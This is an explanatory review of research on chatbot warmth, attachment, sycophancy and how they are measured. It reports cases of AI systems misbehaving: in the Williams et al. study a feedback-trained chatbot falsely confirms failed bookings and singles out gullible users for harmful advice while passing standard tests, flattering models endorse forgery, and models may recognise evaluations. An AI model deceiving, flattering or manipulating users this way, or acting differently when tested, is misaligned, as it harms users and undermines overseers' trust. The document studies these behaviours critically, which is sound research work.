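| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers say the 23% of participants whose sadness rose while their liking fell showed signs of dependency. Liking fell for 41% of all participants and sadness rose for 68%, so if the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% would have landed in this group by chance (0.41 × 0.68). The actual share was smaller, which means wanting and liking tended to move together. The classification also depends only on the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose ratings barely changed.

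The comparison between warm and cold models is more informative, because chance should affect both equally. The researchers report a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that one more person would be in the group for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. That is a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points (1/23). Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with warm models were in the group, compared with 21% of those with cold ones.

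The p-value for this difference was 0.025, but the test was one-sided, testing only for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the conventional threshold. The evidence is stronger for the combination closest to a companion app. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed their personal lives with a warm model, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one (p = 0.002). The "harm" in both figures is a pattern of ratings, and the trial found no sign that warm models damaged people's health on average.

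### Sadness, goodbyes and coming back

Feeling sad that something has ended also differs from wanting more of it. Readers can be sad to finish a novel without wanting to read it again. Robinson and Berridge's evidence for wanting came largely from behaviour, such as how hard rats would work for food or which button cocaine users pressed.

Kirk and her colleagues included one behavioural measure. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% of people did it. Those people had reported much more sadness than the others (66 points against 36).

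Warm models did not significantly increase goodbyes on average. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, as the theory would predict, but goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest one, perhaps because some people were curious whether it would say something kind. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

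People may also say goodbye out of politeness, as many users of companion apps do. But politeness should apply after one conversation too, and the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as in the single-session trial. Warmth also made a difference only after a month. This supports the idea that some attachment had developed, although people may simply feel that it is ruder to leave a chatbot without a word after a month of conversations.

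The best test of wanting would be whether people came back without being paid. Participants in this trial received a bonus for completing each week, so their attendance is weak evidence of the chatbot's appeal. The researchers could have left it running for another month after the payments ended and counted visits. The trial also included conversations about whether participants would keep taking part and whether they would donate some of a £5 bonus to charity, but the researchers left those results for a separate paper. The donations could show whether people who have grown attached to a chatbot are more willing to do what it suggests.

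The choice of model also limits the results. Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the leading models even in 2025. Its jokes and confessions may have become repetitive, in which case people might like a better model for longer. A better model might also create stronger attachment.

### A friend, a tool or something conscious

The warm models changed people's beliefs as well as their feelings. On a scale from tool to friend, people placed warm models 14.5 points closer to friend than cold ones, although most still saw the chatbot as more of a tool. People who used warm models also rated AI assistants as seeming more conscious (by 11 points), and they were more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious and has feelings (by 4.9 points). A single session did not change people's belief in real consciousness.

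Warmth also created at least one false impression. Among people whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, those with warm models rated their chatbot 13 points higher for seeming to remember them. Giving the chatbot a real memory had little effect on attachment.

These shifts make it hard to treat the trial as a case of influence through motivation alone. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend, possibly one with feelings, has a reason to be sad when it is shut down. The timing is compatible with the belief causing the sadness, since people's view of the chatbot as a friend settled by the end of the first week, while their sadness kept growing. But enjoyable conversations could also have produced both.

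However, people didn't find warm models any more helpful than cold ones, so a belief that the warm models were more useful can't explain why they wanted more AI companionship. To separate the effects of belief and reward, researchers could tell half of the participants how the chatbot produces its friendly replies and whether it can remember its users. If those participants saw it less as a friend than the others did but were just as keen to return, beliefs about the chatbot would explain little of its appeal.

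### How warm ordinary chatbots are

Few people use a chatbot with a steering vector, so the researchers also estimated how relationship-seeking ordinary models are. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the steered Llama at a λ of 0.28, roughly halfway between Llama's normal behaviour and the level with the strongest effects.

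This comparison depends on one AI model's judgement of single replies, and it doesn't cover models released in 2026. Models may also show more or less warmth in a long conversation than in response to a single prompt. But the estimate suggests that the trial's results are relevant to general assistants as well as companion apps. In the year before the trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support, mostly through assistants such as ChatGPT.

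### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested ChatGPT over a similar period. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

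The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that people who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. But this comparison adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, and the voices affected that time. People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day typing, 5.6 minutes with the neutral voice and 6.2 minutes with the engaging one. Ten minutes a day was therefore more unusual for someone who typed than for someone who used the engaging voice, so comparing people with equal use loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

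The revised version reports no significant effects of the voices or subjects on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were at the start. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so some people might have used ChatGPT more because their month was going badly. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

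Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased attachment, whereas Fang and colleagues, in the OpenAI and MIT trial, found that an engaging voice had no effect on dependence. Differences between the trials could explain this. Kirk's main comparison included models that the researchers had deliberately made cold, while everyone in Fang's trial used some version of GPT-4o, which was probably fairly friendly already. Kirk's trial also had about twice as many people, and an effect of six points out of 100 is easy to miss in a smaller trial.

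### Confiding in companions

Surveys of people who already use companion apps tend to show less encouraging results. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 1,131 Character.AI users, in which those who confided more in the chatbots tended to have lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who looked to chatbots for emotional support also tended to have lower well-being.

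The university's account states that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but correlations can't establish cause. Unhappy people have more to confide, and people with few friends have fewer people to confide in. In Kirk's trial, which avoided this problem through random assignment, a month of personal conversations had only a tiny effect on emotional health. But the trial limited people to a few minutes a day and recruited from the general population, so it could easily have missed harm to isolated people who talk to a companion for hours.

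Following people over time can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots seemed to make them lonelier. But greater use was not followed by a further decline in feelings of social connection. The researchers urged caution because their analyses were exploratory.

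If lonely people do turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result, the relief they get from each conversation could still lead them to use chatbots more. This would be negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. None of these studies measured whether relief after one conversation made the next one more likely.

### Whether it can be an addiction

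Some users are sure they are addicted. Shen and colleagues analysed Reddit posts and comments and found three main patterns: some people were absorbed in role-play, some were attached to a companion, and some could not stop asking questions. The third pattern suggests that a chatbot doesn't need to act like a friend to hold someone's attention. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), users said they couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, and saw their work, studies or relationships suffer. One person reported chest pain when they weren't chatting.

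The researchers compared these accounts with psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction. In an addiction, the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood and conflicts with the rest of their life. They also need more of it over time, feel bad without it and relapse after trying to stop. The accounts fitted well, but some of this agreement was inevitable because the researchers had found the forums by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and for posts that matched definitions of behavioural addiction. The accounts show that some people have serious problems, but not how many people have them or whether the chatbot caused them.

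Psychiatrists and psychologists disagree about what to call such problems. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue that intensive chatbot use can fit the framework of a behavioural addiction and might contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. Critics reply that there is too little evidence of real harm to establish a new addiction, and that researchers shouldn't turn ordinary habits into disorders.

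The review of 12 studies that Dolan describes, led by Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University, reached conclusions closer to the critics' view. Under its strict definitions, the studies did not establish either attachment or problematic use. An attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, misses when they are apart, and relies on as a secure base for exploring the world. Problematic use means losing control over an activity, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite harm.

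The evidence is too weak to settle whether chatbot addiction exists. The 12 studies covered very different technologies, from physical robots to modern chatbots, and the reviewers don't claim to have found every relevant study. The records of their original database searches no longer existed, so they had to reconstruct and recheck their selection.

Kirk's trial doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers asked about sadness and reliance, which cover parts of attachment, but not about whether the chatbot gave people the confidence to explore. The trial's "dependency" group contains people whose ratings moved in opposite directions, whether or not they had lost control of anything. For comparison, the World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite negative consequences, typically for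 at least 12 months. Kirk's participants spent less than an hour a week with the chatbot for four weeks, on a schedule the researchers had set.

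## Chatbots trained on user approval

Kirk and her colleagues made their chatbots warm on purpose. A chatbot can also become flattering without anyone intending it, because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people often give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

### From ratings to behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies by predicting how much people would like them. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for ChatGPT that combines several scores,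 including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users.

The student with the Spanish exam might paste in a paragraph she has written and ask if it is any good. The chatbot could tell her that it reads beautifully, or it could point out that two verbs are in the wrong tense, which would help her more. When people compare such replies, 60% choose the compliment.

Many reward models turn scores into predicted choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r is a reply's score:

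P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

To predict 60%, the reward model has to score the compliment higher than the correction by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on such scores changes a chatbot's replies. In an idealised version of training, the chance of each reply is its original chance multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the chances add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the chatbot originally gave the compliment 20% of the time and the correction 80%, training changes those percentages as follows.

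| Strength of training (β) | Chance of the compliment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Four in ten people preferred the correction, but after strong training hardly anyone gets it.

Training on user approval doesn't always make a chatbot more flattering, even when a majority prefers flattery. If people slightly prefer most compliments but overwhelmingly reject a few absurd ones, flattering replies can have a lower average score than other replies. Training also changes little if the chatbot almost never flattered anyone to begin with.

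Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions, then generated 64 replies to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies got a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and less often on the others.

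Ratings can also make a chatbot more truthful, and in this test they favored truthfulness on most questions. But the test used questions with known answers, and a rater has no such answer to check when a user asks, for example, whether she was right to be angry with her sister.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, this bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, as with the thumbs-up button in a chatbot app. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture.

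### Training for longer conversations

A company can also train a chatbot on what users do instead of how they rate it. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early commercial example from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained a reward model on whether users kept talking. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent any message after it. For each turn, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, four in some of the tests, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. Hackenburg and colleagues used much the same technique to select persuasive replies.

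Chai tested the method by randomly giving some users the chatbot with the reward model and others the same chatbot without it. With the reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer, and user retention over the following month was more than 30% higher. (If 10% of new users would normally still be active after 30 days, a 30% increase brings that to 13%.) The reward model also improved with more data, and the gains had not levelled off at 24 million examples.

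This is strong evidence that selecting replies for predicted engagement changes how much people use a companion app, but weaker evidence about why. The underlying model was small and often dull by later standards, so users may have stayed because the stories got better. The training label was also the same whether a user was delighted, arguing or trying to leave politely, so training could have rewarded pleas to stay. However, in the later audit of goodbyes, Chai's app used manipulative replies much less often than the four other companion apps that used them. Chai may have changed its methods by then, but the audit gives no sign that training for longer conversations had made its chatbots unusually likely to press users to stay.

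### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a chatbot is trained on user approval and some users reward harmful replies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones.

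In one setting, users described a temptation and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence. It told a chef who had survived a heroin overdose that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. In another setting, users asked for a booking, but the booking system returned an error they couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

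Training a chatbot on user approval strengthens whatever behaviour earns good ratings, whether it influences users through motivation or through belief. One user may give a good rating because the chatbot says what he wants to hear, and another because she believes something false.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting susceptible. The chatbot could see notes from earlier conversations, which revealed whether a user was, for example, gullible or independent. After training, it gave harmful advice to the susceptible users and behaved normally with the rest. Two versions of a user called Mateo sent the same message about shouting at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered the independent Mateo help with his anger, but told the gullible one that his family and staff were weak and that he needed to assert his dominance. No one had instructed it to treat the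 two groups differently, but doing so earned the highest total score.

This behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are affected, a random sample of 50 users has about a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

The safeguards did not work well either. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful advice, although it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. That helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from falsely confirming failed bookings to the subtler tactic of trying to talk users out of going. One user who wanted a film festival pass had mentioned worrying about subtitles,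 so the chatbot suggested watching a shorter film first.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward these replies, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward them. The notes about each user were also unusually revealing, though further tests with subtler clues gave similar results. The study does show that a company can't rely on most of its users having good judgement, because training can teach a chatbot to single out and exploit the rest.

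### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreement. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

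The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users. According to a *New York Times* investigation reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, a version known internally as HH had won the trials because users returned to it more often, although the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

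The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. A chatbot that learned to flatter while being trained to please users should also do well when tested on whether it pleases them. The expert testers were useful because they applied a different standard.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy as part of its release process, and to block a release over problems with the chatbot's behaviour even when user trials look good.

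Later models seem to have improved. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a table of test results, lists preliminary figures for GPT-5 that show sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also added a test for emotional reliance.

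OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone the same month because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, and that it aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A chatbot can be warmer without agreeing more, but a company that judges both warmth and agreement by return visits may struggle to increase one without increasing the other.

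### Changing what training rewards

One remedy is to lower the score of replies that agree with a user's mistake. In the Spanish example, subtracting 0.41 from the compliment's score would cancel its advantage, so the chatbot would keep giving the compliment 20% of the time however strong the training. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement also changes the chatbot's other behaviour as little as possible. They cite earlier work in which a penalty reduced sycophancy, but have not tested whether their version preserves the benefits of training.

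Penalizing agreement requires a program that reliably detects it, and the chatbot may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. For instance, it could leave out an objection without saying that the user is right. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when, after filtering, their chatbot stopped falsely confirming bookings and instead discouraged users from making them.

Another remedy is to ask users for their approval later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The student can better judge whether the compliment was deserved after her exam. In Kirk's trial, the warm models' lead in engagingness shrank by more than half over a month, so later ratings would have rewarded warmth less. But a late rating is hard to attribute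 to one reply among hundreds, and users who never learn of a mistake will stay satisfied with it.

Companies could also rely more on paid raters who did not write the prompts, since a rater has less reason to enjoy a compliment addressed to someone else. Williams and colleagues add that the chatbot usually has no information about the rater, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. Raters can still prefer kind replies to accurate ones.

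The simplest change would be to stop training on users' ratings and use them only to look for problems. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, criticises OpenAI for never promising this. The change would remove one incentive to flatter, but would not help if the company still chose between finished models by counting return visits.

### What affirmation does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, then tested how this endorsement affected people. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

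The overall figure of 49% comes from three sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48% above that of people who had answered the same questions. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these. The third set described harmful actions such as deception and forgery, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The overall figure is apparently the average of these three numbers. If so, it is a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase over zero is undefined.

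The rates for advice and harmful actions also exclude replies that didn't clearly affirm or reject the action. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions took a side. An endorsement rate of 47% among those means that roughly a tenth of all the replies, which is still a lot, endorsed harmful actions such as forgery and deceit.

Newer figures from Anthropic for its chatbot, Claude, are lower but follow a similar pattern. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, with lower rates for other subjects.

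In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 2,405 Americans received a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done in a conflict. In two studies, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the Reddit disputes. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated on scales from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference in ratings between those who received affirmation and those who received criticism.

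| Study | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Yet people rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% better, trusted their source more and were 13% more inclined to consult it again about similar questions.

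The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. The word "dependence" in the paper's title also overstates what they measured, which was trust and the intention to return after a single exchange.

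Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a published comment on the study, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but questions the comparison with humans. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the main objection, that highly rated comments from strangers may be a poor guide to real social life, where people flatter each other too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role, and that users often treat the same chatbot as both an assistant and a neutral adviser. Their results also held when paid online workers supplied the human judgements. The objection casts some doubt on the 49% figure, but it doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two replies with each other.

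### Whether people want ever more of it

Two newer studies suggest that people's preference for more flattering chatbots levels off. If it didn't, training on approval would keep making chatbots more flattering.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails they had written: an ordinary version, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two made deliberately sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version stayed accurate on 82% of questions, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

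In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to a version instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest decided alone. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that it would push them apart.

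The more sycophantic version did not significantly change the gap between the two groups, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. That is plausible for an investment, where an unfamiliar consideration can easily change someone's mind. In a quarrel, though, the chatbot has only one person's account, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

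Together, the studies suggest that people dislike a chatbot that agrees less than they are used to but don't reward one that agrees much more. This resembles the peak at moderate warmth in Kirk's trial. If this pattern holds, training on average ratings should eventually stop adding flattery. A minority of users could still want far more flattery without it being visible in the average, and a chatbot that remembers its users could learn who they are.

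### Reward or testimony

When a chatbot tells a user "You were right," the remark is both pleasant and a claim about the facts, so it is hard to tell whether it influences the user as a reward or as testimony. The experiments on rewarding opinions had the same difficulty with an interviewer's "good." People may come back to a flattering chatbot because flattery feels good, or they may change their minds because an apparently well-informed adviser agrees with them, and come back because they trust that adviser.

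Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that testimony alone will make even an ideally rational person too confident if a chatbot chooses its examples to fit what she already thinks and she assumes that it doesn't. They tested this with 557 people who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 feels confirmed, while 2-8-14 would have shown her that she was wrong.

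When the chatbot gave random examples that followed the rule, 29.5% of people discovered the rule. Only 5.9% did with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, about as few as with a chatbot instructed to confirm every guess (8.4%). Another chatbot was instructed to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but wasn't told which examples to choose, and 11.8% of people discovered the rule with it. The difference between 5.9% and 11.8% could be due to chance, but if praise were the main obstacle, the fewest people should have succeeded with the chatbot that praised them most.

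Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest the same. The adviser's verdict had a large effect on how right people felt, while a warm, human-sounding style had no significant effect. Affirmation also had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective, as we would expect if they were treating the affirmation as evidence.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison so far. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots about subjects such as gun control and abortion made attitudes more extreme and more certain. People considered these chatbots unbiased and preferred them to chatbots that challenged their views. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that some chatbots in the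 third experiment supplied facts for the person's side, while others only validated the person's view. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and the validation accounted for most of the enjoyment.

Flattery seems to both please people and change their attitudes, but through different components. If enjoyment determines the ratings, training on approval will mainly increase validation, which by itself did less to change attitudes. But enjoying one conversation isn't reinforcement, and Rathje and colleagues did not follow people for weeks to see whether validation brought them back. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, includes a three-week study and reports that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel like more work over time. A chatbot could then become more attractive by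 comparison without its replies getting any better.

An experiment could separate the effects of reward and testimony by giving people one without the other. Participants would describe a real quarrel to a chatbot and be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The chatbot would tell the first group that they had been right. It would tell the second group that a stranger in a nearly identical quarrel had been right, which carries the same information but is less of a compliment. It would praise the third group for something unrelated, such as their clear writing, and decline to take sides. The researchers would then ask all participants how right they thought they had been, and count how often they opened the chatbot over the next month without being paid to.

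If affirmation changes minds because people treat it as testimony, the second group should feel almost as justified as the first, and the third group should not. If affirmation brings people back because it is rewarding, the third group should return almost as often as the first, and the second group less often. The comparison wouldn't separate the two effects perfectly, because people may take the stranger's verdict personally, and some of the third group will probably interpret the chatbot's refusal to take sides as agreement.

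## Detecting influence through reward

Suppose the student with the Spanish exam tells the chatbot at eleven at night that she is going to bed, and it replies, truthfully, that her past tenses have improved a lot this week. If the chatbot gives such compliments mostly when she is about to leave, they may keep her up, but someone checking the log for false claims would find nothing wrong. The chatbot could also become curt whenever she cuts a session short, which involves no claim.

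Influence through reward depends on when the chatbot is warm and on what the user does next. To detect it, researchers have to compare many replies and connect them to people's behaviour, whereas a false claim is visible in a single reply.

### Benchmarks for single replies

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that researchers give to many models to compare their replies. There are usually too many replies for people to read, so another language model scores them.

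*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards what serves the company and away from what they intended. It used 660 prompts, some written by hand and the rest by language models. In a typical prompt about user retention, someone has had an awful day, has nobody to talk to and asks the chatbot to be a friend. Three judge models assessed whether each reply tried to create a sense of friendship, and found that 77% of replies to the retention prompts did. The judges found sycophancy in only 13% of replies to the prompts testing for it, in which the user typically promoted a conspiracy theory or pseudoscience.

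The models are from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are out of date. The 77% rate would be hard to interpret even for a current model. The user asked for a friend, so a warm reply could be ordinary kindness or an attempt to draw the user in, and the test ends too early to tell which.

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) began with 53 Reddit posts by people describing their relationships with AI companions. They identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had three language models write prompts that showed these behaviours. For each of the 368 prompts, a judge model rated the reply as low, medium or high on traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery or questions that prolong the conversation. It also rated traits that set boundaries, such as suggesting that the user talk to a friend or a professional.

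All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or lover, but it and Gemma 3 set the fewest boundaries with users who described problems such as grief or loneliness. An overall score would not have shown this difference. Longer replies were also more likely to show any of the traits, so a company could lower its companionship score just by shortening the chatbot's replies.

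Rumage (2025) describes HumaneBench, a benchmark from the company Building Humane Technology with 800 scenarios and eight principles, one of which is respect for users' attention. Three judge models, with some scoring by hand, assessed 15 chatbots in their default state, when told to put users' wellbeing first, and when told to ignore it. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) reports that the chatbots did poorly on respect for attention. According to ForkLog, they nudged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation even in their default state, and 10 of the 15 became harmful when told to ignore wellbeing. The default behavior is better evidence of what users ordinarily encounter, while the shift under instruction shows how easily a company could make a chatbot manipulative.

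### Models as judges

These scores depend on the accuracy of the judge models. Kran and colleagues had people label 1,680 replies and compared their labels with those of the judges. On sycophancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89% of the time, but it flagged only 35% of the replies that people had called sycophantic. The published figures imply that people used this label for about 8% of replies, so a judge that never reported sycophancy would have agreed with them about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for such agreement by chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.27 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT-4o.

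*UXBench* compared the judgements of 26 models with data from real users. Every model was better at recognising good replies than bad ones, by 27 to 88 percentage points, and models also gave higher scores to other models from the same family. A model that tends to approve of what it reads is poorly suited to detecting flattery.

Using judges from several companies helps reduce favouritism compared with using a single judge, as Kirk and colleagues did to score 100 models, but several judges can still make the same mistake. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA's measures with three judges, who gave three different ratings in only about 1.57% of cases. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because even judges choosing at random among three possible ratings would all differ in just 22% of cases. The figure also doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the judges.

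Newer benchmarks use whole conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test with more than 800 measures and 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. A longer conversation could reveal that a chatbot's replies turn cold after the user says goodbye. But simulated users can't show whether a real person would have stayed up to keep talking or come back the next day.

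### System cards

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, a grading model checks whether replies break the company's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The score is the share of replies that comply, so a score of 98% would mean that 2% of the test replies broke the policy. The score doesn't measure how many users are dependent.

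OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including ones from real use. That comparison covers far more than emotional reliance, so it can't show whether people depend less on the newer model. OpenAI also cautioned, in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that a model may recognise a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. A model that recognised a benchmark prompt about loneliness might answer it more carefully than it would answer a lonely person.

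### Conversations with real users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated this risk in the rest from none to severe. Language models then summarised groups of similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats.

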